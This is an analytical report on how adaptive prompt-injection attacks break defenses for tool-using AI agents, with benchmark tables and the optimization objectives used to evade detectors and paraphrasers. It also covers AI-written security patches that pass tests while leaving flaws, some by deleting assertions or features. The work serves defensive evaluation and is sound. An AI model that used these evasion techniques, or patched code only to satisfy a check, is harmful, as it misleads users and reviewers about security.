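Eight of the twelve defenses were tested against the search on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and a calendar while some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, which covers MetaSecAlign, a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B. Each success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieved the goal at least once.

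| Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
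| MetaSecAlign | 2% (its developers' figure) | 96% | 37 | 73% |

The fixed attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo. It was enough to show that Spotlighting and PromptGuard did very little for Gemini, since the attack success rate stayed close to the undefended model's 30%. The fixed test was most misleading for PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, the defenses that scored best on it.

MetaSecAlign's training did have an effect. The fixed template succeeded against ordinary Llama 3.3 70B in 35% of cases, and against MetaSecAlign in 5% when Nasr and colleagues ran the test themselves. The search succeeded against ordinary Llama in 100% of cases and against MetaSecAlign in 96%, though the median number of queries rose from 14 to 37. The training therefore adds little protection against an attacker who can make a few dozen queries.

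PIGuard looks like the strongest filter, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, against 74% without it. Some of its resistance probably comes from blocking harmless material too. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would remain as resistant if someone tuned it to interrupt ordinary work less often. The attack success rates reported above for MELON, 76% for attackers who didn't know its design and 95% for those who did, come from tests on Llama 3.3 70B, where the fixed template had succeeded in 23% of cases.

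The choice of underlying model mattered at least as much as the choice of defense. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed template every time, with or without a defense, but the search succeeded 75% of the time against it when it had no defense. Adding Spotlighting lowered this rate to 47%, and adding PIGuard lowered it to 49%, the lowest rates in the study. Nasr and colleagues believe that several parallel runs per case would break these combinations too, but did not test this.

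The other four defenses were tested against the trained attacker on different benchmarks. The attacker succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, compared with 96% for the gradient attack, and in all cases against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against StruQ, it usually posed as a higher authority, such as the system's own instructions. For Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make a model meant to judge a text's sentiment classify it as spam or not spam instead, without setting off the detector. It redefined the terms of the task rather than openly replacing it, and the hijacked model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

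These numbers can't be used to rank the defenses. The researchers picked whichever attack they expected to work best on each one, the benchmarks differ, and results varied a good deal between runs of the search, so PIGuard's 71% might have been 60% or 80% in another run. When attacking a filter, the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score for every attempt, which someone who plants instructions on a web page normally would not. But the search mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and against most defenses half of its successes came within a few dozen. A real attacker could make that many attempts if the system gave any feedback at all. The study left out designs that restrict what an injected instruction can do, because those designs would have made the attack impossible in most of the selected cases.

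### Five hundred human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges paired a user's task with an attacker's goal in AgentDojo. Participants typed in the outside material, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. Shorter attacks earned more points, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200.

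The participants collectively beat every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of those. The comparison favors the people, since up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario while the search had one run of 800 queries. Only three individuals tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. The participants did find attacks that the search missed, but much of their advantage came from having many people try.

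Counting individual submissions gives very different numbers. Against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate per submission was 0.0% after rounding, compared with 5.8% without the defense. Against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 43.7%, compared with 28.8% without. Spotlighting probably did not make the model so much weaker. The participants differed in skill, and the prize for brevity encouraged anyone with a working attack to resubmit it in shorter versions, each of which counted as another success. The rate per submission mostly reflects who took part and how often they tried. Whether anyone succeeded matters more for the security of a system.

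### Separating adaptation from strength

Earlier in 2025, a smaller study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), had reached a similar result for agents. It tested eight defenses with full white-box access on two small agents, one built on Vicuna-7B and the other on Llama 3 8B. The 100 test cases came from InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions meant to harm the user directly or steal data.

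Their basic attack adds an optimized string $S$ to the planted instruction $I_a$ and lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P\big(\text{target} \mid \text{Prompt}(I_u,\, I_a \oplus S)\big),$$

where $I_u$ is the user's request, $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text, and the target is the beginning of a response in which the agent uses the tool the attacker wants. The loss falls as that response becomes more likely. To get past a detector as well, Zhan and colleagues added a second term,

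$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}},$$

in which $\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}}$ falls as the detector becomes more confident that the text is harmless, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two aims. Carlini and Wagner had beaten image detectors by the same principle. A fine-tuned detector that had flagged 61% of the original attacks flagged 1% of the new ones against the Vicuna agent and 10% against the Llama agent.

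One of the defenses paraphrases outside material before the agent reads it, which normally scrambles a string the attacker has optimized. To get around this, the attackers trained a second string to make the paraphraser reproduce the first one intact. Every adaptive attack in the study succeeded in more than half the cases.

Much of the increase in success rate may come from optimization in general and not from adapting to the defense. The original planted instructions, with no optimized string, succeeded in 56% of cases against the undefended Vicuna agent and in only 9% against the undefended Llama agent. An adaptive rate above 50% on the Llama agent is therefore far higher than the fixed attack achieved even with no defense. To separate the effect of optimization from that of adaptation, a tester can optimize attacks against the undefended model and then switch the defense on. *Lessons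 from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test of this kind on Gemini 2.0 and classifies it as non-adaptive, although a program had optimized every attack in it.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven defenses on AgentDojo with two small models, using five fixed attack templates and six automated attacks that revise their text after watching the agent's behavior. For each defense, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. The average increase across the two models was 15.8 points.

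He and colleagues tested fixed and adaptive attacks on different cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks, which are resource-intensive, ran on 40 selected because the undefended model was already vulnerable there. On undefended Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate rose from 46% with fixed attacks to 58% with adaptive ones. Since there was no defense to adapt to, harder cases and stronger attacks alone can produce a rise of that size.

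Some defenses show a much larger jump. PIGuard's highest rate on Qwen3-4B rose from 6% to 50%, MELON's from 6% to 30% and MetaSecAlign's from 5% to 25%. Prompt Sandwiching, which had looked mediocre at 26%, rose only to 28%. Someone choosing by the fixed results would have strongly preferred PIGuard to Prompt Sandwiching, but PIGuard was the weaker of the two under adaptive attack. MetaSecAlign's 25% is far better than its 96% in the study by Nasr and colleagues, but the two figures are hardly comparable because the underlying model and the cases were different and the search here was limited to 200 queries.

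### Defenses tested by their own developers

He and colleagues also propose a defense, RETA, and report that it withstands adaptive attacks. RETA trains the model to reason, before each action, about whether the action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot change. Another model generates the training attacks and is rewarded for attacks that succeed, with a further reward for disguising its instructions in ways that earlier attacks had not.

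An earlier experiment had persuaded the researchers that variety was necessary. When they rewarded the attacking model for success alone, it converged on two templates. A defender trained on its output became worse at resisting one unfamiliar type of attack, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Image defenses trained on weak attacks had failed in a similar way. The adaptive search still succeeded in 50% of cases against a defender trained only on fixed attacks. Training on the more varied attacks reduced this to 17.5%, and the complete method reduced it to 7.5%.

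None of the six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 7.5% of the time against RETA on either model, and the averages were 2.9% and 3.8%. These are good results, and the agent's performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly. But 7.5% of 40 cases is three successes, so the true rate on cases like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 20%. On Qwen3-4B under adaptive attack, the agent finished the user's task 56% of the time with RETA, compared with 69% with MetaSecAlign, partly because the agent with RETA sometimes rejected information it needed.

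The researchers who built the defense also chose the attacks and ran them. All six attacks were automated, and the four with budgets given in queries were allowed between 80 and 260 per case. The researchers also noticed that the model sometimes wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway, which an outside attacker would probably try to exploit first.

*FATH* (2024), an earlier example, describes a defense based on authentication and reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 0% of the time in several settings. Its developers made these attacks by modifying an existing attack with wording aimed at each defense. The attacks were adaptive, but they used a prepared template that could not improve after failing, whereas the attacks of Nasr and colleagues improved over dozens of queries. A developer's own adaptive test is better evidence than a fixed one, but Tramèr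 and colleagues overturned this kind of evidence for thirteen image defenses.

### The first attempt and the fifteenth

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines what an attacker gains from repeated attempts. In its 21 scenarios, the defending model has tasks such as keeping a password secret or judging a submitted paper fairly. The attacker is also a language model, which has up to 15 rounds and remembers all its earlier attempts and the responses. The defending model starts each round afresh, as if in a new chat. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests altogether.

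| Defending model | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly different figures, 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds. In both versions, the success rate after one round is almost useless for predicting the rate after fifteen, and the rate was still rising when the contests ended.

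More attempts would help even an attacker who learned nothing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 1\%$ and $k = 15$ this is 14%, close to the result for Gemini. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on three scenarios with two attackers, each given 15 attempts. Only one attacker could see its earlier attempts and the responses. It won 13 of 36 contests and the other won none, so in these scenarios the attacker's success depended on learning from the defender. The scenarios may exaggerate this effect, because the researchers had revised them so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds.

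The defender benefits from memory too. In another test on three scenarios, the attacker won 57% of contests when the defending model kept no memory between rounds and 31% when it kept the conversation in memory. An attacker who can open a new session for every attempt removes that advantage.

Jain and colleagues then recorded the attack sequences from 62 successful contests and replayed them unchanged. The attacks worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two models. A collection of successful attacks on one system is therefore a poor test of another, even if an adaptive attacker produced every attack.

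Their results also show that a defensive prompt can modestly reduce an adaptive attacker's success, though not in every scenario. They added a paragraph telling the model to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. With the attacker still adapting, the attack success rate across six scenarios fell from 41% to 26%. It fell to zero in 45 contests in each of two scenarios where the attacker forged some kind of authority, but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario.

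### Attempts in developers' system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities and safety tests at release. Anthropic's 2026 system cards report prompt-injection results by number of attempts. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates an external benchmark from tests with adaptive attackers, which cover coding, computer use and web browsing. The later cards for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 add a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for attacks that work.

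VentureBeat reported that results for Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

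The coding results for later models are harder to interpret because the success rate could be a share of attempts or of scenarios. According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), the card for Claude Fable 5 gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% of attempts succeeded, there were 0.8 successes per scenario on average. If 0.41% of scenarios had any successful attempt, the model was nearly immune.

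For comparisons between models, Anthropic uses benchmarks from the security firm Gray Swan. In late 2025, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported, strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 followed on July 24. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces its comparison:

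| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 20.0% |

The models differ widely on the same benchmark, which suggests that developers can make real progress. It is less clear whether the attacker adapted to each model. Under the formula above, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time if each had a 0.2% chance, and about 7% of the time if each had a 0.5% chance. The reported rates are a little lower, so there is no sign that attackers improved with practice, though differences in difficulty between the test cases could hide an improvement.

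The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlights another result from the same card, a 0% success rate for attacks on the browser agent across 129 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, and that bound would apply only to attackers as capable as the ones Anthropic used. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

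## How many AI-written patches fail tests beyond the original exploit?

Tests of language-model defenses usually use dozens or hundreds of attacks, but tests of security patches often use only one. An AI system receives a vulnerable program and a proof-of-concept exploit, then edits the code. Its patch passes if the program builds, the exploit no longer causes a fault, and the project's existing tests still succeed. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* and found that most leading repair systems rely on such tests, some without running the project's existing tests. These tests need no human judgment and resemble the checks that software projects already run on every change.

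Evaluations usually use the same proof of concept to guide the repair and to test it. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. The AI agent gets the faulty input, a sanitizer's report on the crash, and a command that runs the input again after each edit. It can keep editing until the command reports no error, which means it has already passed the security part of the test. *P2Patch* (2026), which describes a repair system that attacks its own patches, likewise warns against checking a patch only with the evidence used to produce it.

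### Patches that fit only the test

Automated program repair had this problem before language models wrote patches. Earlier repair tools searched through large numbers of small edits for one that passed a set of tests. Researchers call a patch that passes the tests "plausible", and say it "overfits" if it is still incorrect.

*Crash-Avoiding Program Repair* (Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury, 2019) gives an example from FFmpeg, a video software collection. To decode one kind of image, a routine needs width + 4 bytes of free space in a buffer, where width is the image's width. It checks for only width + 3, so a file that leaves exactly width + 3 bytes makes it write past the end. The correct patch changes the 3 to a 4. Given the crashing file and a list of permitted kinds of edit, the search produced 1,807 plausible patches. The table compares the original condition and the correct one with two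 of the others.

| FFmpeg rejects the file if the free space is | width + 2 bytes free | width + 3 bytes free (the crashing file) | width + 4 bytes free |
|---|---|---|---|
| below width + 3 (original) | rejects | overruns the buffer | decodes |
| below width + 4 (correct) | rejects | rejects | decodes |
| at least width + 3 | overruns the buffer | rejects | rejects a valid file |
| below width + 5 | rejects | rejects | rejects a valid file |

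The usual test covers only the column for the crashing file, where all three patches behave the same. The patch that rejects files with at least width + 3 bytes free reverses the check and creates an overflow that the original program didn't have. The patch that rejects files with fewer than width + 5 bytes free is safe, but it makes FFmpeg refuse some images it should open. Only the reversed check is a security failure, but a stricter test should reject both patches.

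### An array that was never packed

Shen and colleagues show how an AI agent can go wrong in the same way with CVE-2022-1276, a vulnerability in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler translates a program into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that a virtual machine then carries out. If a function call has up to 14 arguments, the compiler puts each in its own register, but it packs 15 or more into an array in a single register. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to determine which arrangement to expect.

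Certain assignments also carry a keyword argument and the value to assign. These bring 13 ordinary arguments to a total of 15, so the compiler should start packing at 13. One line of the compiler sets this limit correctly, but a later line compares the count with 14, so the compiler leaves all 15 arguments unpacked when exactly 13 are ordinary. At a count of 15, the virtual machine reads the arguments from an array. It therefore treats an ordinary value as the array's address and reads memory that it should not touch.

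The sanitizer catches the bad read in the virtual machine. Its report includes the crash stack, which lists the functions running at that moment. The compiler has already finished by then, so its faulty function is not on the list. mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The AI agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the value is an array.

The proof of concept assigns to part of a string, and the new check stops it. A similar assignment to part of an array goes through a different routine and still causes the bad read. If the first argument of the string assignment is an array, the check passes, and the virtual machine treats that array's contents as the whole argument list. The program then continues with the wrong data instead of crashing.

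The example comes from SEC-bench, an earlier benchmark of 300 repair tasks that tests each patch against a single proof of concept. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of these tasks, and 81% of its patches changed a function on the crash stack. That is often the right place for a fix, but in 92 of the tasks the developers had made theirs outside the crash stack, and the agent still changed a crash-stack function in 64% of those.

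Shen and colleagues suspect that memorization also inflates the score, because the vulnerabilities and their fixes are public. They measured the similarity between each AI-written patch and the developers' patch and counted a score above 0.75 as a sign of memorization. GPT-5.6 Sol's patches exceeded that threshold in 8.3% of tasks when the model saw only the vulnerable code, and in 22.0% when it worked through Codex with access to the whole project. This is weaker evidence of memorization than it appears, because an agent that can explore the project should also be better at working out the natural fix, and a missing bounds check may have only one.

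### Changed behavior in PVBench

When developers fix a vulnerability, they often add a test that specifies how the program should now handle the proof of concept. Yu and colleagues collected 209 vulnerabilities with such tests from 20 open-source C and C++ projects and published them in March 2026 as PVBench. The repair systems never see these held-out tests, which are used only to score their patches.

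Yu and colleagues ran three repair systems, PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-agent, each with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4. Each of the six combinations made five attempts per vulnerability, for 6,270 attempts in all. Of the 2,952 patches that passed the usual test, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' later tests. The failure rate ranged from 32% to 50% across the combinations.

The 42% figure is not the chance that an attacker can get past an accepted patch, as one of the paper's examples shows. In the programming language PHP, the function `range` lists the numbers or letters between two endpoints. PHP gives each type of value a numeric code, with 6 for a string. To check that both endpoints were strings, the function added their codes and tested whether the sum reached 12. Codes 5 and 7 also add up to 12, so the function could treat other types of value as strings and crash.

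The developers corrected the condition, and `range(9.9, '0')` now counts down from 9.9 to 0.9, as PHP's rules for mixed arguments require. The AI-written patch raises an error unless both endpoints are strings. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it fails the developers' new test because the call should return ten numbers instead of an error. The patch breaks programs that rely on mixed endpoints, but it doesn't give attackers a new way to exploit PHP.

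Yu and colleagues sorted all 1,250 failures by comparing each patch with the developers' own. In 680 cases, the patch was in the right place but violated the program's specification, as in the PHP example. Another 55 showed poor coding practice, such as an overflow check that the compiler may legally remove. The remaining 515 were labeled "incorrect root cause" because they changed a different function from the developers' patch. Many of these probably leave other routes to the flaw, as in mruby, but nobody tested this by attacking them.

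Some of the failures may not reflect faults in the patches. The developers' test for one crash in Python requires the program to raise a `TypeError`, so a patch that raised a different exception would presumably fail even if it was safe. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) reports that five security tests in its own benchmark had rejected valid alternative fixes, and that correcting those tests raised the models' solve rates by 3 to 7 percentage points.

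Some bad patches also passed the later tests. Yu and colleagues read all 1,702 patches that passed and judged about 74% equivalent to the developers' fix. They found 172 that merely got around a check, for example by deleting an assertion or reserving far more memory than the program needed. If these 172 also count as failures, 48% of the patches accepted by the usual test were wrong.

For 28% of the vulnerabilities, the systems produced patches that passed the usual test, but all of them failed the later tests, so repeated attempts would not have helped. For another 31%, every patch that passed the usual test also passed the later ones. Whether a patch was sound seems to have depended heavily on the vulnerability, so a benchmark's choice of vulnerabilities can change its failure rate considerably.

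Ordinary bug repair has a milder version of the problem. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined accepted patches for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from Python projects. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. In additional tests written by a language model, 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' patch in at least one case. The researchers checked 77 of these by hand and found 28.6% certainly incorrect. The others differed in ways that the task description left open or that the researchers could not clearly call wrong.

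### Fuzzing the patched program

To find out whether a vulnerability survives a patch, a tester needs more inputs that could trigger it. Meta's AutoPatchBench, released in April 2025, uses fuzzing to generate them. The benchmark contains 136 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, each with a crashing input and a reference patch that people have judged correct.

An AI-written patch must first build and stop the original crash. The testers then fuzz the patched program for ten minutes through the harness that found the flaw. A harness is a small program that feeds generated inputs to the code under test. Finally, they run inputs from the fuzzing on both the AI-patched program and the program with the reference patch. They stop both programs after the patched function returns and compare the arguments, return values and local variables. If these match, the two programs probably handled the input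 the same way.

Meta tried several language models on 113 of the simpler vulnerabilities. The models' patches stopped the original crash in about 60% of cases, but passed all three stages in only 5% to 11%. Security experts examined 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived ten minutes of fuzzing, and accepted five. The comparison of program states had passed all five and caught 32 of the 39 that the experts rejected. Meta doesn't report how many of those 39 left the vulnerability open and how many damaged the program in some other way.

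These success rates are weak evidence of how well current agents perform. The models are old, and Meta's simple patch generator prompted them to assume that the cause was in one of the functions on the crash stack. No model following those instructions could have repaired the compiler in mruby.

### Replaying crashes from the vulnerable program

PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues published in September 2026, has 213 tasks from 32 projects. They chose vulnerabilities whose known fix lies outside the crash stack. To make memorized fixes useless, they moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it. They also checked every reference patch by hand.

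Each patch is tested on two collections of inputs, one that triggers the vulnerability and one that is harmless. Both collections come from two ten-minute rounds of fuzzing. The first round, directed fuzzing, starts from the proof of concept and follows the same path through the program up to some branch, then leaves that path. The second, undirected fuzzing, uses a standard fuzzer to try to cover as much of the program as possible. Directed fuzzing found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with 4 for undirected fuzzing.

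The researchers then run every input on the vulnerable program and on the program with the reference patch. An input that crashes only the vulnerable program is a variant of the proof of concept, and one that causes no error in either program counts as harmless.

An AI-written patch passes the security test if none of the variants triggers a sanitizer error. It passes the semantic test if the harmless inputs cause no new sanitizer errors, the program's output on them matches that of the program with the reference patch, and the project's unit tests still pass. Meta's comparison may reject a patch that reaches the same result by different steps. Shen and colleagues avoid this by comparing final outputs, such as decoded values or written files. A patch solves a task if it passes both tests.

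The table shows six of the eleven agents, and its last column can be calculated from the first two. Atlantis and RoboDuck are systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in automated vulnerability repair.

| Agent | Stops the original proof of concept | Passes the security test | Passes the semantic test | Solves the task | Share of patches passing the first test that fail on a variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
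| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% | 16% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% | 23% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% | 23% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% | 22% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% | 27% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% | 14% |

Codex stopped the original proof of concept in 207 of the 213 tasks and solved 126 (59%). Of the 81 patches that stopped the original but did not solve the task, 33 failed on at least one variant. Each of these 33 has a known input that gets past it, so the measured bypass rate is 33 out of 207, or about 16%. The other 48 stopped every variant but failed the semantic test. The share of tasks Codex did not solve, 41%, is therefore a large overestimate of how often the test found a way past a patch.

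How often an agent stops the original proof of concept is also a poor guide to which agent to use. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped it far more often than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, yet solved slightly fewer tasks. The semantic score means little by itself, because an unchanged program usually behaves as before and can therefore pass the semantic test. RoboDuck passed that test more often than it stopped the original proof of concept.

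In about half of Codex's 81 failures, the patch was a local check near the crash, as in mruby. In one task from rdkit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged the array that was about to overflow, but other inputs carried the same bad values to arrays further on. Claude Code stopped an overflow in assimp, which loads 3D models, by rewriting a loop, but this changed the number of faces in the loaded models. The AI Cyber Challenge system Buttercup prevented a crash in the network tool nDPI by deleting the code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

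Patches that seem only to break a program's function may also leave its vulnerability in place. Shen and colleagues inspected 18 Codex patches that had failed only the comparison of outputs and concluded that none had properly fixed the vulnerability. Most had changed code further along and left the original error in place. No one had found an input that crashed these patched programs, but a longer search might. They also read the Codex patches that passed every test and found that 7.1% left part of the cause unfixed.

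Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's share of solved tasks only from 59.2% to 61.5%. These figures may not apply to other vulnerabilities, because Shen and colleagues selected cases in which the crash report points to the wrong place. Agents would probably do better on a random sample.

### What fuzzing can miss

Meta fuzzes the patched program, whereas Shen and colleagues fuzz the vulnerable one and replay the resulting inputs on the patched one. PatchBench's attack set is therefore fixed before the agent writes its patch, though it is much larger than a single proof of concept. This makes the 16% for Codex a lower bound on the share of those patches an attacker could get past.

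A fixed set gives every agent the same inputs and lets a tester check beforehand that each one triggers the intended vulnerability. But a crash found by fuzzing the patched program might come from an unrelated bug. Meta reduced this risk by keeping only cases in which about ten minutes of comparable fuzzing found no new crashes with the reference patch applied.

But Gao and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that inputs generated for the original program may not test a patched one properly, since each patch changes how the program treats its inputs. The FFmpeg patch that reversed the check is an example. The dangerous file leaves width + 2 bytes free. The original program rejects this file, as it does many others, so a fuzzer that looks for new paths through the original has no reason to keep it. If the file happened to be among PatchBench's harmless inputs, the check for new sanitizer errors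 would catch the bad patch. A fuzzer running on the patched program would detect that the file takes a new path and would probably explore further.

Fix2Fit, a tool by Gao and colleagues, compares many candidate patches at once and favors inputs on which they behave differently. This search removed up to 60% of the plausible patches because they crashed. It could not remove patches that never crash, such as the one that rejects anything below width + 5. When someone supplied the correct results for five to ten of the new inputs, the tool removed up to 93% of the plausible patches.

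Even a fuzzer running on the patched program usually doesn't use information about what the patch changed, whereas the agents in the next section read the patch and look for another way to exploit the program.

Time is another limit. Both benchmarks fuzz for ten minutes at a time, while an attacker targeting a widely used program can continue for weeks. The harness also limits the search, since one that only opens image files will never find a flaw in the code that saves them. A fuzzer with a sanitizer mostly detects crashes and memory errors. It would miss mruby continuing to run with the wrong arguments, or a web service executing a command that it should have refused.

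### The 1Password study

A vulnerability of the last kind appears in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a study by the company's new security research team. Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, passed users' text to an evaluator that could run code hidden in it. The models often neutralized selected characters in the text, which blocked the proof of concept. A sound fix would replace the evaluator with a restricted one. A sanitizer would not catch an attack that used characters the patch overlooked, because the attack need not cause a crash.

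The team asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six recent vulnerabilities in large programs, including Linux and Chrome. It excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model seemed to have looked up the published fix. According to 1Password, 26.0% of the remaining patches were clean fixes, 20.1% removed the vulnerability but wrongly changed the program's behavior, and 53.9% left it open, introduced a new one, or both.

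According to the accompanying paper, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, the model that wrote each patch graded it in a fresh session, and the other model graded it too. The researchers averaged the two results and flagged disagreements for human review. The models could compare each patch with the published fix, but the 53.9% is still based on their judgment, not on a demonstrated attack against each patch. It isn't directly comparable to PatchBench's 16%, because the two figures measure different things.

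The team also put wrong information about the vulnerability in some prompts to imitate the confusion of real development. The share of clean fixes was 31% with carefully checked information and 15% with wrong information, so the overall average depends on how many prompts contained wrong information. CyberScoop notes that the study did not include newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The study has drawn heavy criticism. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, points to arithmetic errors and to the study's claim that little earlier work existed, which it makes without citing AutoPatchBench. Hussain also links to a post in which the security firm Trail of Bits calls the benchmark misleading. Neither critic is entirely independent, since Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on patching open-source software and Hussain used to work there. 1Password has since acknowledged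 that its constraints may have limited what the models could achieve, and it has released the patches, so others can test them by running attacks.

Another critic, in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, objects that the 26% is given without a human rate for comparison. The objection is fair, because people write overfitted patches too. While preparing PatchBench, Shen and colleagues found that an existing dataset listed a developers' change to the graphics library Skia as the fix for a buffer overflow. The change altered how the fuzzer's input was read, so the old crashing file no longer triggered the crash, but the overflow remained.

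## What happens when an attacker tries again on patched code?

In July 2025, Microsoft had to patch the same two vulnerabilities twice within two weeks in SharePoint Server, which companies and public bodies run on their own machines to store and share documents. One vulnerability let attackers get past authentication, and the other let them run code on the server. Together they let outsiders take control of a server without a password. Researchers call this attack ToolShell.

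Microsoft released the first fixes on July 8. Eleven days later, in Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025), the company warned of attacks on vulnerabilities "partially addressed by the July Security Update". By July 21 it had published second fixes for all three supported versions. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, classes the two newly numbered vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-53771, as bypasses of the July 8 fixes. (A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a public catalog.)

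Independent researchers confirmed over 400 servers as compromised between July 17 and 21, according to the *ToolShell Exploitation Threat Report* from the security company Rapid7. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) names two Chinese state groups among the attackers, and a third group that began deploying ransomware on July 18. Intruders also stole cryptographic keys from the servers, so Microsoft told customers to replace their keys as well as install the updates.

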